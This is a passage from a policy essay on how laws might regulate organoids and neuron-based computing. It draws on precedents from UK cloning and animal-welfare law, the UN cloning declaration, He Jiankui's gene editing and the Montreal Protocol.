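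A law that defines something by how it is usually made can miss versions made another way. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but a cloned embryo isn't made that way. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act therefore didn't cover cloned embryos, and less than three weeks later Parliament passed an emergency law against human reproductive cloning. Higher courts eventually overturned the ruling. A law on "organoids" could similarly miss a flat culture, a slice of tissue or some structure that nobody has invented yet.

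### Octopuses and crabs

British law's protection of octopuses is the best precedent for protecting something whose sentience is uncertain. The law on animal experiments originally covered only vertebrates, but it now also covers all cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, so scientists need a licence to experiment on them. Parliament extended the law because of evidence about behaviour and nervous systems, even though no test could prove what an octopus feels.

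Crabs and lobsters have weaker protection. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises them as sentient, following an evidence review led by Jonathan Birch. The Act set up a committee that can examine whether government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare, but it doesn't require a licence to experiment on a crab. A government can therefore recognise that a being may be sentient before deciding how much to restrict its use.

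The same approach could work for neural tissue, with two changes. First, Parliament would have to amend these laws or write a new one, because an organoid isn't an animal. Second, a committee that judged types of tissue would have to meet regularly and require companies to submit new designs before selling them. Scientists could study octopuses for decades before the law protected them, because octopuses change little from year to year, but engineers can change a culture in a few months.

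### Are there precedents for a global agreement?

Governments have coordinated on dangerous technologies before, as campaigners for a worldwide ban point out, but the record on human biology is mixed. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, yet the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty. Some governments wanted to ban all human cloning, while others wanted to protect cloning for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

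A treaty on neural computing could fail in the same way. Governments might agree to stop companies from renting neurons as processors, but a ban that included research would divide them. Participants at Asilomar described a similar split over research on monkeys and other primates, which is a national priority in some parts of the world and is being banned in others.

Gene editing shows the risk of relying on guidance. By 2018 scientific bodies had repeatedly said that it was too early to create babies from edited embryos, but the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Several organisations then worked on the problem, but a participant at Asilomar observed that few, if any, still give it continuous attention.

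The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is a more encouraging example. Every country eventually joined it. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Silicon chips are already a substitute for living neurons, so most countries would give up little by joining a narrow agreement. They would have more to lose if neural computing became cheaper than silicon, or if armies came to think they needed it.

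A worldwide agreement may not be necessary yet. The two companies that rent out human neurons online are in Australia and Switzerland, and the newest rack is in Singapore. Those three governments could regulate nearly all of the known trade by adopting similar licences. New firms might then start elsewhere, perhaps in the United States, where companies are already trying to turn neurons into computers. But the first three countries would have tested rules that other governments could adopt before they had industries of their own to protect.
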